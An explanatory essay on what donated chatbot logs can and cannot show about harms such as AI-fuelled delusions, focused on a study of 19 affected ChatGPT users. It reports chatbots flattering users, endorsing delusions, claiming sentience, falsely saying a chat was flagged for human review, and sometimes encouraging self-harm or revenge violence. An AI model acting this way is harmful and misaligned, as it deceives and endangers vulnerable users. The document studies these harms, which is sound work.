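# What donated chat logs from affected users can and cannot establish about AI harms

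## What is a donated chat log, and what would evidence of harm have to show?

A donated chat log is a record of a person's conversations with a chatbot, given to researchers by that person or, after a death or illness, by the family. Researchers began collecting these logs in 2025, when people reported that long exchanges with ChatGPT and similar products had harmed them. These users and their families mostly describe delusions, suicidal crises and dependence on the chatbot. Almost nobody outside the companies can otherwise see what a chatbot wrote to a person in the weeks before a breakdown.

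One affected user is James, a father from New York State who works in technology, whose story Gold told for CNN in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. For nine weeks in 2025, James believed that ChatGPT was sentient and that he had to free it, and he built a computer system in his basement to house it. He told his wife he was making something like an Alexa, and the chatbot praised the cover story. His delusion ended when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who had spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematics. James later shared his logs with CNN. Both men now help moderate the Human Line, a support group for affected users and their relatives. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), its moderators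 invited researchers and reporters to meet members who wanted to tell their stories, and many donated logs have reached researchers through the group.

### How a log gets from the account to the researcher

A ChatGPT user can request a copy of their chat history in the settings menu or through a separate web form for privacy requests. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export can take up to seven days. If the user requested it through settings, the download link works for 24 hours, and only for someone signed in to the same account. Users need access to the email inbox or phone number linked to the account and may have to prove that they own it, which could prevent a bereaved family from getting the record. People who use ChatGPT through an employer's business workspace have no export button.

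Users can also obtain their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Article 15 gives people a right of access to the personal data a company holds about them, and the company has one month to answer, as *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains. Article 20 adds a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided. Most large companies meet both duties by letting users download a file, which *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) calls a data download package. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared the responses of major online services and found that the amount of data varied greatly between them.

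Researchers have used these routes to reach two different groups of people. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 regular ChatGPT users through a paid-survey site, without regard to harm, and paid each $5 for their conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, sought out people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Some of their 19 donors uploaded files through an online survey. Others gave logs through the Human Line Project, which had identifying details removed from the logs before the researchers saw them.

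### What the file holds and what it lacks

The download is a compressed folder containing the conversations in JSON, a text format meant for software, and a viewer page for reading them in a browser. Karnam and colleagues list the main fields: the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, an identifier for each conversation and message, the time of creation, the type of content and the model that produced the reply. A researcher can use the times to count messages per night or find the first day on which a strange idea appears. The model's name matters because a company may change the model behind the same product several times a year. Both can be lost, for instance when a donor sends copied text or screenshots instead of the export. Moore and colleagues could not establish the model for nine of their 19 donors.

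According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat disappears from the account as soon as the user deletes it, the company normally erases it within 30 days, and neither the user nor support staff can recover it. Temporary chats, which users can switch on for a single conversation, never enter the history unless the user saves them. They may still draw on what the system has stored about the user, according to OpenAI's guide to data use. A person who deleted the chat from their worst night out of shame will donate a log that lacks the conversation a researcher would most like to see.

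The effects of ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user and brings them into later conversations, are harder to trace. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, searched the exports of 80 ordinary users for the confirmations that appear when the memory tool saves something, then traced each one to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 saved entries, 96% of them saved without an explicit request from the user. An export can therefore show when a memory was saved, but it is much harder to recover which stored details shaped a particular reply weeks later. Some affected users think this influence on later replies is what mattered. Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer who twice went to meet a soulmate that ChatGPT had invented, blames the change that let the chatbot refer to all past conversations. She told CBS News, in *She waited for a soulmate who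 never showed up*, that many people she had met began to spiral at that point.

Other gaps arise because the file covers one account with one company. Brooks finally stopped believing ChatGPT's claims when he took them to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and that conversation is in Google's records. At the time he was hardly sleeping, did not eat regularly and was contacting government agencies. We know this largely because he told reporters. A user's copy also leaves out the company's own warning signals. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read all of Brooks's chats and concluded that OpenAI already had classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, which could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks. An export also contains no medical history or diagnosis unless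 the user typed one in.

### The words for the harm

The lack of a diagnosis matters because the terms in public use come partly from psychiatry and partly from the press. A delusion, in the diagnostic manual that Moore and colleagues quote, is a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Brooks may not have met this definition, because he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for what he calls reality checks and gave up his belief soon after Gemini contradicted it. A clinician who had examined him in those weeks might have been able to tell whether his belief was fixed or he was relying on one bad source of evidence. Psychosis is the broader condition, in which delusions occur together with hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and trouble functioning in daily life.

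AI psychosis is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies it both to people who develop delusions and to people whose existing delusions deepen, which are very different harms to attribute to a product. The label may also overstate the range of symptoms. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) points out that accounts of such cases mention hallucinations and thought disorder far less often than delusions. Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" because they consider it broader and because it refers to a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

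A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms or elaborates them. Stanford University (2026), announcing the work of Moore and colleagues, stresses that the chatbot gives comfort and attention without pushing back. The term leaves open whether the chatbot's agreement drives the growth of the beliefs or the reverse.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user regardless of merit. Olisaeloka and colleagues trace it to training that rewards models for seeming helpful and pleasing users. It is a trait of the chatbot rather than a symptom in the user. For example, a chatbot that calls a dull poem a masterpiece is sycophantic, but this usually harms nobody.

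### Four claims that need different evidence

Public debate about these cases tends to conflate four claims: that the chatbot said a certain thing, that its words harmed a certain person, that more use brings more harm, and that chatbots harm a certain number of users. A donated log is much better evidence on some of these claims than on others.

A chat log is the best evidence there is that a chatbot said something, provided the log is authentic and includes enough of the surrounding conversation to interpret the statement. It does not show that the statement was true. ChatGPT told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation for human review at OpenAI. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found this so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained that ability, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Context can also change what a passage means.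 James now thinks that an earlier conversation about sentient AI set off a role-play that he did not recognize as one. Someone who read only the later chats would see the chatbot announce its own awakening for no apparent reason.

Whether a chatbot's words harmed a particular person depends on what would have happened to that person without them. If someone takes a tablet for a headache and feels fine an hour later, the tablet may have worked, or the headache may have been about to pass. The tablet's effect is the difference between how the person feels at that hour and how they would have felt without it, and nobody can observe both. In a UCSF article (2026), Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes three possibilities for patients with psychosis who use chatbots heavily. The chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, it may bring on psychosis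 in someone who would never otherwise have had it, or it may make people who were always going to fall ill do so sooner or more severely. The same transcript could fit all three, even though without the chatbot the patient would have been just as ill in the first case, well in the second, and ill later or less severely in the third.

Confounding and reverse causation both make it hard to show that chatbot use caused a harm. Confounding occurs when a third factor produces both the supposed cause and the harm. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, for example, because they are more likely to smoke. One of the UCSF patients, who had been using a chatbot heavily, became convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself behind. She had also gone days without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either might have contributed to both her long chatbot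 sessions and her delusion. Reverse causation occurs when the harm, or its early stage, leads to the behaviour. In Sarma's example, a patient takes a lot of showers because they are becoming manic, meaning that their mood and energy are abnormally high. Courts face the same difficulty and distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can cause a harm at all, from specific causation, whether it did so in one person.

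The claim that more use brings more harm describes a dose-response pattern, in which a larger exposure goes with a larger effect. For example, skin that reddens after an hour in the sun burns after four. Finding such a pattern requires people across the whole range of use, including light users and people who were not harmed. Even then, the pattern can mislead. People who take the most painkillers have the worst headaches, but this alone doesn't show that the pills cause the headaches.

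Donated logs from affected users are also selected on the outcome, meaning that people enter the study because the harm has already happened. The recruitment page of SPIRALS, the Stanford-led group behind the work of Moore and colleagues, opens with a question about whether visitors have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. That is a sensible way to find cases, but it limits what one can learn from them. Suppose that 70 of the 100 people at an airport's lost-luggage desk have lost a black suitcase. This doesn't show that black suitcases are more likely to go missing, because most suitcases may be black. One needs a comparison group of similar cases without the harm, which here means the bags that arrived. If 70 in every 100 of those are also black, colour makes no difference. If only 40 are, the odds of loss for a black bag are three and a half times those for any other (70/30 divided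 by 40/60). Similarly, even constant flattery in a harmed user's log means little until someone has compared it with the logs of users who are well.

Even a good comparison group would not show how often the airline loses bags. That requires the base rate, which is how often something occurs in a defined population over a defined time. If the airline lost 100 of the 20,000 bags checked in that week, the base rate would be one in 200. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, has heard from more than 400 people with similar stories, according to CBS News. Turning that count into a rate would require the total number of chatbot users in the population those people came from, a rule for what counts as harm, and some idea of how many affected users never wrote to him.

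### The rival kinds of evidence

Several other kinds of evidence bear on the same claims. In a case series, clinicians describe a group of patients. Platform telemetry is usage data that a chatbot company collects on all or a sample of its users. A cohort study follows people over time and records their use before anyone knows who will come to harm. A randomized trial assigns people at random to different chatbots or different amounts of use.

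| Evidence | What it observes | Who chooses the people | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from affected users | Messages on both sides | The donors, because of the harm | None |
| Logs from ordinary users | Messages on both sides | Researchers, from volunteers | Possible within the sample |
| Surveys of affected users and relatives | What people remember | The respondents | Usually none |
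| Case reports and case series | Symptoms, history, treatment, sometimes chats | Clinicians | Usually none |
| Searches of health records | What clinicians wrote down | Researchers, from all patients of a service | Other patients |
| Transcripts in lawsuits | Passages that the parties file | Plaintiffs and their lawyers | None |
| Platform telemetry | Use and messages at scale | The company | Other users |
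| Cohort studies | Use and symptoms over time | Researchers, before the harm | People who use chatbots less |
| Randomized trials | Outcomes under assigned use | Researchers, with chance assigning the use | Yes, by design |

The third column matters as much as the last. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered written accounts from affected users and from their partners, relatives and friends. It therefore reached people who would never have handed over a transcript, but again only those with something to report. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes how clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the centre's own mental health records. That search started from everyone in treatment, but it could find chatbot use only where a clinician had mentioned it. Telemetry covers by far the most people,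 but the company also decides what the public sees. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

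## What do the logs of people who report harm contain?

Moore and colleagues give the fullest answer in a study posted as a preprint in March 2026 and later published at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from their 19 donors. Some of their figures are well supported, but others depend on automatic labels that the researchers often rejected when they checked them by hand.

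### How 19 people came into the study

The researchers ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists also referred people whose stories they had already investigated. The rest of the logs came through the Human Line Project. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, said the group had referred 12 of the 19 cases and had helped 357 people in its first year (Patriquin, 2026, *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*). Moore and colleagues thank Brisson and Allan Brooks for connecting them with participants.

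Most of the sample therefore comes from the few members of one support group who were willing to share their conversations. People who join such a group have usually concluded that the chatbot misled them. Someone who still believes the chatbot is alive has little reason to join or to answer a survey about harm, so researchers are likely to get their log only if a relative sends it. This tilts the sample towards people who recovered, although one of the 19 died by suicide.

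The same people appear in several other papers. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the same 19 people to model how user and chatbot influence each other from message to message. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed passages from 18 of those people's logs to newer chatbots. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine affected users, and Moore and colleagues say that they and their co-workers interviewed many of the log donors. Some donors had also given their logs to reporters. These papers and news stories largely describe one small group of people, though a reader who finds them separately could take them for independent confirmation of one another.

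### What the researchers looked for

The team read through the transcripts but could not label every message by hand, so they wrote a list of codes, which are defined labels for messages, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts". Five researchers started from samples and the only three complete logs they had at the time. With a psychiatrist on the team, they cut an initial 53 codes to 28, covering sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and harm to oneself or others. The definitions are fairly strict. For example, a chatbot message counts as a claim of sentience if it states or implies that the chatbot has feelings or is conscious, but "I understand what you are saying" does not count.

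Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, then labelled the messages. It read each message together with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of at least seven counted as a match for most codes, but the researchers required at least nine for the codes about harm and a few others, to reduce false alarms.

The codes are meant to exclude fiction, but a model given only a message and the three before it cannot detect a role-play that began much earlier, like the one James thinks he was in. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, but report that some errors remain.

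### What they found

The stories in the logs vary widely. Around half involve pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and around half involve the belief that the AI is sentient. In six logs the user developed rituals, for instance a special greeting to check that the chatbot was still the same one. One person was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character that the chatbot played. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's personas. A third challenged the chatbot's claims with articles and remarks from acquaintances. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had uncovered something that others wanted to suppress.

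On average, 15.5% of a donor's own messages expressed a delusion. The chatbot endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of its messages and claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of its messages contained some form of sycophancy. Moore and colleagues calculated a rate for each donor and averaged those rates, so a person who gave 125 messages counts as much as one who gave 121,415.

They also report that more than 45% of all messages show signs of delusions. Patriquin restated this as chatbots expressing delusion in nearly half of the messages, but the figure includes users' messages as well as chatbots', and a message counts if any of eight codes applies. One code covers mystical talk of awakening or emergence. Another covers chatbots overstating their abilities, which by the code's definition would include promising to keep something private.

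After human review, Moore and colleagues identified 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves. In response, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. Only three donors wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones, so these percentages may mostly describe how chatbots treated a few people.

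The preprint gives conflicting figures for three of these results. It reports sycophancy in both more than 80% and more than 70% of chatbot messages. It gives both 17% and a third for the rate at which the chatbot encouraged violence, and both 15 and all 19 for the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. The figures to use are more than 70%, 33.3% and 15 of 19, which appear in the summary that Moore and colleagues posted with the citation of the conference version. The 17% is probably a mistake, since 16.7% is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence. Both counts for romantic interest may be right, because 15 is the number of users with at least five such messages.

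### What the design settled in advance

Before the analysis, the researchers excluded eight logs in languages other than English, logs in formats that were hard to process, such as images, and logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They do not say how many fell into the last group. Because of this last exclusion, the presence of delusional content in every log studied is a result of how the logs were selected and cannot count as a finding.

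The exclusion also weakens some findings that sound more specific. Moore and colleagues report that all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient and discussed subjects such as awakening and consciousness. Both are among the delusional codes that the team used to decide which logs to keep. This made it much more likely that every user would show both, though it did not guarantee it, because a log needed only some of this content to qualify.

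The sample did not include people who became suicidal or dependent on a chatbot without developing delusions, so the study is weak evidence about two of the three harms that affected users most often describe. Its 69 suicidal messages come from people whose logs also contained delusions, and chatbots may respond differently to someone who is suicidal but has no delusions.

The choice of codes also raises the rates. The researchers picked codes partly because they looked harmful and partly because they were common in the logs they had read, which helps explain why the codes were frequent in those same logs. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of the behaviours also occur in conversations without delusions, and they warn against using the codes to tell delusional logs from others.

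One donor supplied 31% of all the messages, and two donors together supplied 48%. The collection is large enough to describe the donors in great detail, but another thousand messages from the same person add almost nothing to what we know about other people, so the sample size for any statement about users in general is 19.

We also know little about the 19 participants. According to the text of the preprint, three men and one woman gave their gender and age, and all were between 30 and 55. The appendix has these details for five participants. The researchers had no official diagnoses. The chatbot model is unknown for nine participants according to the text, but for eight according to the appendix and Mehta and colleagues. Where the model is known, 81% of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. Moore and colleagues consider this too little data to compare the two models.

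### How far to trust the labels

To test the labelling, the researchers took 20 messages for each of the 28 codes, 560 in all. Gemini had flagged half of them as matches, and the other half were chosen at random. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. All the judges had co-written the paper and knew the codes well, so they probably agreed more than outsiders would have.

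They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Gemini and the majority of the human raters gave the same answer for 77.9% of the messages. But Gemini said yes to 53% of them and the humans to 34%, and two raters who answered at random at those rates would still agree 49% of the time. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the raters covered:

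(77.9 − 49) / (100 − 49) ≈ 0.57

The model's agreement with the human raters was 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the raters themselves. That is almost as good as one could hope for, given how often people disagree about these messages.

Agreement between Gemini and the humans varied widely around this average, depending on the code. It was 0.03 for chatbot messages that express friendship and 0.89 for claims of sentience. Moore and colleagues single out the code for a chatbot that misrepresents its abilities and report agreement of only 0.08, but the counts in their appendix give 0.25, which is still poor. The table lists some of the main results with the number of flagged messages that people confirmed.

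| Label | Result in Moore and colleagues | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of its messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
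| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 69 messages | 69 of 81 |
| User expresses violent thoughts | 82 messages | 82 of 133 |
| Chatbot encourages or facilitates violence | 179 messages | 3 of 10 |

The rate for claims of sentience looks sound. The overall picture of sycophancy does too, because praise and encouragement alone account for 65% of the chatbot's messages and people usually confirmed that label. Some of this may not be sycophancy, though, since the code for praise includes ordinary reassurance, and the sycophancy group also includes restating what the user has said, which therapists do on purpose. The claim that chatbots gave users or their ideas grand significance in more than a third of messages is much less reliable, because people rejected most of the flagged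 examples and barely agreed with each other on what counts (kappa 0.17).

Two researchers reviewed every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They kept 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed the false alarms but could not recover messages that Gemini had missed, and the strict cutoff of nine makes misses more likely. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such tools can also overlook suicidal thoughts expressed in euphemisms.

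They did not review the chatbot's replies in the same way. The finding that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases relies on Gemini's labels, and in the test people confirmed only three of ten messages labeled as encouraging violence. The labels for discouraging violence and for facilitating self-harm were no more accurate. Gemini may be more accurate when the reply follows an openly violent message, because the subject is clear, but the true rate could still be well below a third. Two people could read all of the roughly 28 such replies in an afternoon.

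### Correcting a raw share

If we know how often a labeller errs, we can adjust its totals. This takes two figures: precision, which is the share of flagged messages that really fit the code, and recall, which is the share of all fitting messages that the labeller finds. Mehta and colleagues report that Gemini flagged 27,677 user messages as delusional, or 15.3% of them, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. About 18,500 of the flagged messages would then be correct. If these are 80% of all the delusional messages, the full number is about 23,200, which is 12.8% of what the users wrote:

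15.3% × 0.67 / 0.80 ≈ 12.8%

This is less exact than it looks. The precision and recall match the results for the 20 user messages that people checked for this code. They confirmed eight of the 12 that Gemini had flagged and found two more delusional messages among the other eight. The team had picked half of the 20 because Gemini flagged them, but Gemini flagged only about 15% of user messages in the full logs. The test therefore underrepresents unflagged messages, including the delusional ones that Gemini missed, which makes recall look higher than it is.

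Two of those eight unflagged messages were delusional. If the eight are typical, a quarter of all unflagged messages are delusional, and the true share across all messages is about 31% instead of 12.8%. If the raters had found only one missed message, the estimate would be about 21%. Because the estimate depends so much on eight messages, none of these numbers is reliable until someone has checked a few hundred unflagged ones.

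Across all 28 codes together, however, Gemini seems to have applied codes too often. It applied the code being tested to 49 of the 280 random messages in the test, while a majority of the human readers applied it to only 25. Random messages best represent the logs as a whole, so a typical rate in the study may be about twice what human readers would have found. Ten random messages per code are too few to tell which codes have inflated rates.

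These problems carry over to later work. *DelusionEval* applies the same codes and score cutoffs with a different model, GPT-5.1, but cites the kappa of 0.566 from the original study, in which Gemini did the labelling.

### What the donors left out

Five of the 19 donors gave only one conversation each, presumably one they thought showed the harm, and the data don't reveal what their other chats were like. These five conversations contain less than 1% of the messages, but they carry about a quarter of the weight in averages such as the 15.5% because each donor counts equally.

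Even donors who sent a complete export may have deleted conversations beforehand. The survey made every question optional, and SPIRALS still asks visitors to its website for transcripts but does not require them. People who have lost or erased their chats can appear only in research that does not require chat logs, such as the study of the 185 written reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*.

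Some material is lost during the analysis. When a ChatGPT user edits a message or asks for a new answer, the export stores both versions as branches of a tree. Moore and colleagues had to follow one branch, normally the one active at the time of export. If a user received a sceptical answer, asked for another and got an enthusiastic one, the analysis would usually contain only the enthusiastic answer. Nobody has reported how often this happened, but it could make the chatbot look more agreeable than it was. Researchers could count the discarded answers, because the original files still contain them.

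The researchers also left out hidden entries, such as system instructions, which the user does not see but which can affect a reply. A test by Moore and colleagues in *DelusionEval* suggests how much could be missing. They gave GPT-4o passages from the logs and had it answer again. The new replies showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of cases, compared with 86.2% for the original replies, most of which came from the same model. Much of this drop is expected, because the team had selected passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and a second attempt will tend to be less extreme. But the rerun also lacked the original system instructions and any information ChatGPT had saved from other conversations, and the test cannot show how much of the drop was due to their absence.

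Interviews describe some of what happened outside the chats. The nine people Yang and colleagues interviewed described losing sleep and money and straining their relationships. Some had publicized the work they did with the chatbot, contacted outsiders about it or tried to patent it. They often began with practical tasks and later turned to the chatbot for emotional support, role-play or work on large theories. Several came to see it as an intellectual authority while working on these theories. These accounts match many of the logs, and Moore and colleagues say the interviews support the logs of the people who provided both.

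That agreement makes it less likely that the donors invented their stories. The evidence still covers only people who report such a spiral, because the interviewees also came forward as having been through one. They were also looking back after deciding that the chatbot had misled them. Someone who has since read dozens of similar stories in a support group may describe the start of their own spiral differently than they would have at the time.

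### Replies that chatbots really gave

Most of these objections concern rates, or how far the 19 resemble other users. They don't change the fact that commercially available chatbots sent these messages to real people. One genuine example is enough to prove that something can happen, regardless of the kappa or how the researchers found the donor. One user received the message "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Another believed that he had found a way to travel faster than light, and a chatbot compared him to Einstein. When a user said they wanted to kill employees of an AI company, the chatbot proposed another step first, then endorsed revenge if the user still wanted it.

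Some of the records are easier to authenticate than others. Eight of the 19 donors sent PDF or Word files, which anyone can edit and which don't record when each message was sent. The other 11 sent files in formats that ChatGPT produces. Someone could alter those too, but OpenAI could compare them with its own records for as long as it keeps the conversations. In several cases, journalists had also investigated and confirmed the events described in the logs.

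## Do the logs of ordinary users look different?

Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who came to harm and found that chatbots were sycophantic towards them in more than 70% of messages. If chatbots are sycophantic that often towards all users, sycophancy cannot explain why these 19 came to harm when most users did not. It could still be part of the cause, just as oxygen is part of the cause of every house fire but does not explain why some houses burn and others don't.

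### A worked comparison

Epidemiologists often take people who have a disease and similar people who do not, then look back at what each group was exposed to. This is a case-control study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers search the logs of 100 affected users and 100 ordinary users for a chatbot telling the user that their idea will change history. They find it in 80 of the affected logs and 70 of the others. Dividing the odds of finding it in the first group (80 to 20) by those in the second (70 to 30), as with the lost suitcases, gives the odds ratio:

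(80/20) / (70/30) ≈ 1.7

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. If the harm is rare, an odds ratio of 1.7 means that the harm is roughly 1.7 times as common among users who saw the behaviour as among those who did not. Someone who knew only the 80% figure would probably have guessed a much stronger link. Even this modest link is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.9 to 3.3, which includes 1. With only 19 affected users, 15 of whom saw the behaviour, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 5.2.

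A much rarer behaviour can be more informative. If it appeared in 10% of affected users' logs and 2% of ordinary users' logs, the odds ratio would be 5.4.

The result also depends on which ordinary users the researchers choose. Chatbots change quickly. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's messages in which it presented itself as human-like, for instance by saying it was glad, rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by late 2025. An affected user's log from 2025 would therefore differ from an ordinary user's log from 2023 even if harm played no part. The amount of use matters too, since someone who exchanges 20,000 messages with a chatbot is more likely to see any given behaviour at least once.

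Matching on the amount of use can bias the comparison, however. In the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. If romantic messages prolong use and prolonged use causes the harm, comparing equally heavy users would hide part of the messages' effect.

### Ordinary logs, and who gives them

InVivoGPT, which Karnam and colleagues collected from 300 people, is one possible source of comparison logs. Participants from the paid-survey site Prolific obtained their data under the GDPR and uploaded it to the team's own site. They received $5 for their conversations and could earn another $2 for a survey, $3 for other files, and $1 each for their lists of shared chats and rated replies. The team did not collect the file with names and contact details.

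Most people had these conversations before anyone asked for them, so they had little reason to behave differently for researchers. This is an advantage over WildChat, a large public collection from a chatbot service whose users know in advance that others will see their chats.

But the sample leaves many people out. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so someone who opened an account and fell ill within two months would not qualify. Of the participants, 61% were men, 63% were under 35, only four were 65 or older, and none were children. The sample also excludes people who have died, and people in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to fill in paid surveys.

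Samples of this size would usually miss the harm. If it affected one user in 1,000, a figure chosen for illustration, there would be a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen users included nobody affected. Such samples can still serve as a comparison group, which should consist mostly of people without the harm.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have applied one codebook to the logs of both affected and ordinary users. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues use 16 of the original 28 codes, but they compare newer chatbots' replies with those the affected users originally received. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* examines which chatbot behaviours occur with which features of delusions, but only within 102 reports of harm involving delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) uses matching to make groups of users more comparable and measures delusion-related language,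 but its users are simulated from old Reddit posts.

The missing study looks feasible. Moore and colleagues have published their labelling tool, and Karnam and colleagues have the ordinary logs. Moore and colleagues will not release their own logs in full, and Karnam and colleagues promised not to share theirs with third parties, but each team could run the same tool on its own data. Karnam and colleagues used an OpenAI model for labelling so that no new company would see the conversations, which would rule out Gemini. *DelusionEval* already uses an OpenAI model with the same codes, so both teams could do the same. They would have to do so soon, because the InVivoGPT data must be deleted within three years of the project's end.

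Only crude comparisons are possible for now. The average InVivoGPT conversation has about 12 messages, counting both sides, while the average conversation in the 19 affected users' logs has 82. The median in the affected users' logs is only 14, so a few very long conversations account for much of the difference.

The figures for human-like behaviour are fairly close. About 17% of ChatGPT's messages to the 300 ordinary users expressed an internal state, as in "I am glad", while chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages to the affected users. The two figures rely on different definitions and different labelling models, so they do not show that the groups had similar experiences. Still, it would be misleading to compare the 21.2% with zero, because ordinary users also receive messages with human-like language. A polite expression of gladness might count under either definition,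 even though it is very different from a claim to have awakened, and only a shared codebook could separate the two.

### Users with symptoms of depression

A larger comparison is available for a different harm, depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) draws on 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who were also recruited through Prolific. Participants completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

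| Average share of a person's conversations | 571 people scoring below 10 | 195 people scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Held between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| About problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Expressing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Seeking emotional support | 5.3% | 11.3% |

The last row comes from a subset in which half the conversations were about physical or mental health, so support-seeking is probably rarer in ordinary use. The differences are clear but not large. Even among people with more symptoms, only about one conversation in 18 was about mental health. People with few symptoms had a tenth of their conversations at night, so a few chats at 3 a.m. in an affected user's log mean little.

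ChatGPT's responses differed much less between the two groups. In conversations about health, it recommended professional help at almost the same rate in both, 16.0% and 16.9%. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated conversations from 1 to 5 on eight statements about sycophancy, including one about excessive flattery. The average rating was 3.83 for people with fewer symptoms and 3.86 for people with more.

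After Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for topic, model, date and user characteristics, the remaining gap was 0.026 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.09. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the source of the eight statements, AI raters scored a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one at least two points apart. The study of 766 people therefore had a good chance of detecting a large gap if GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which nobody checked against human judgments, are reasonably accurate.

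One part of the scale, uncritical agreement, differed before adjustment (1.42 against 1.58), but the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero afterwards. The published averages also contain an error, because the total of 3.83 is higher than all three of its parts (1.42, 3.45 and 3.80), which is impossible for an average. Two of the three statements about agreement need reverse scoring. If this was done incorrectly for the separate agreement score, the higher number could mean that ChatGPT disagreed more with the people who had more symptoms.

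Adjusting for topic also changes what the comparison tests, which is now whether ChatGPT treats people with more symptoms differently when they raise the same subjects. If those people more often raise subjects on which ChatGPT tends to agree, they will receive more agreement overall, but the adjustment removes that difference. Sehgal and colleagues think the subjects people bring matter more than any difference in how the chatbot treats them.

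They also tested whether language alone could identify the people with more symptoms. Their best model, based on the kinds of words users wrote, reached an AUROC of 0.591. This means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the model would give the person with more symptoms the higher score 59% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50% and a perfect model 100%. At its standard cutoff, the model would find about 95 of the 195 people with more symptoms and wrongly flag about 184 others. A flagged person would have a 34% chance of being in the group with more symptoms, compared with 25% for anyone in the sample.

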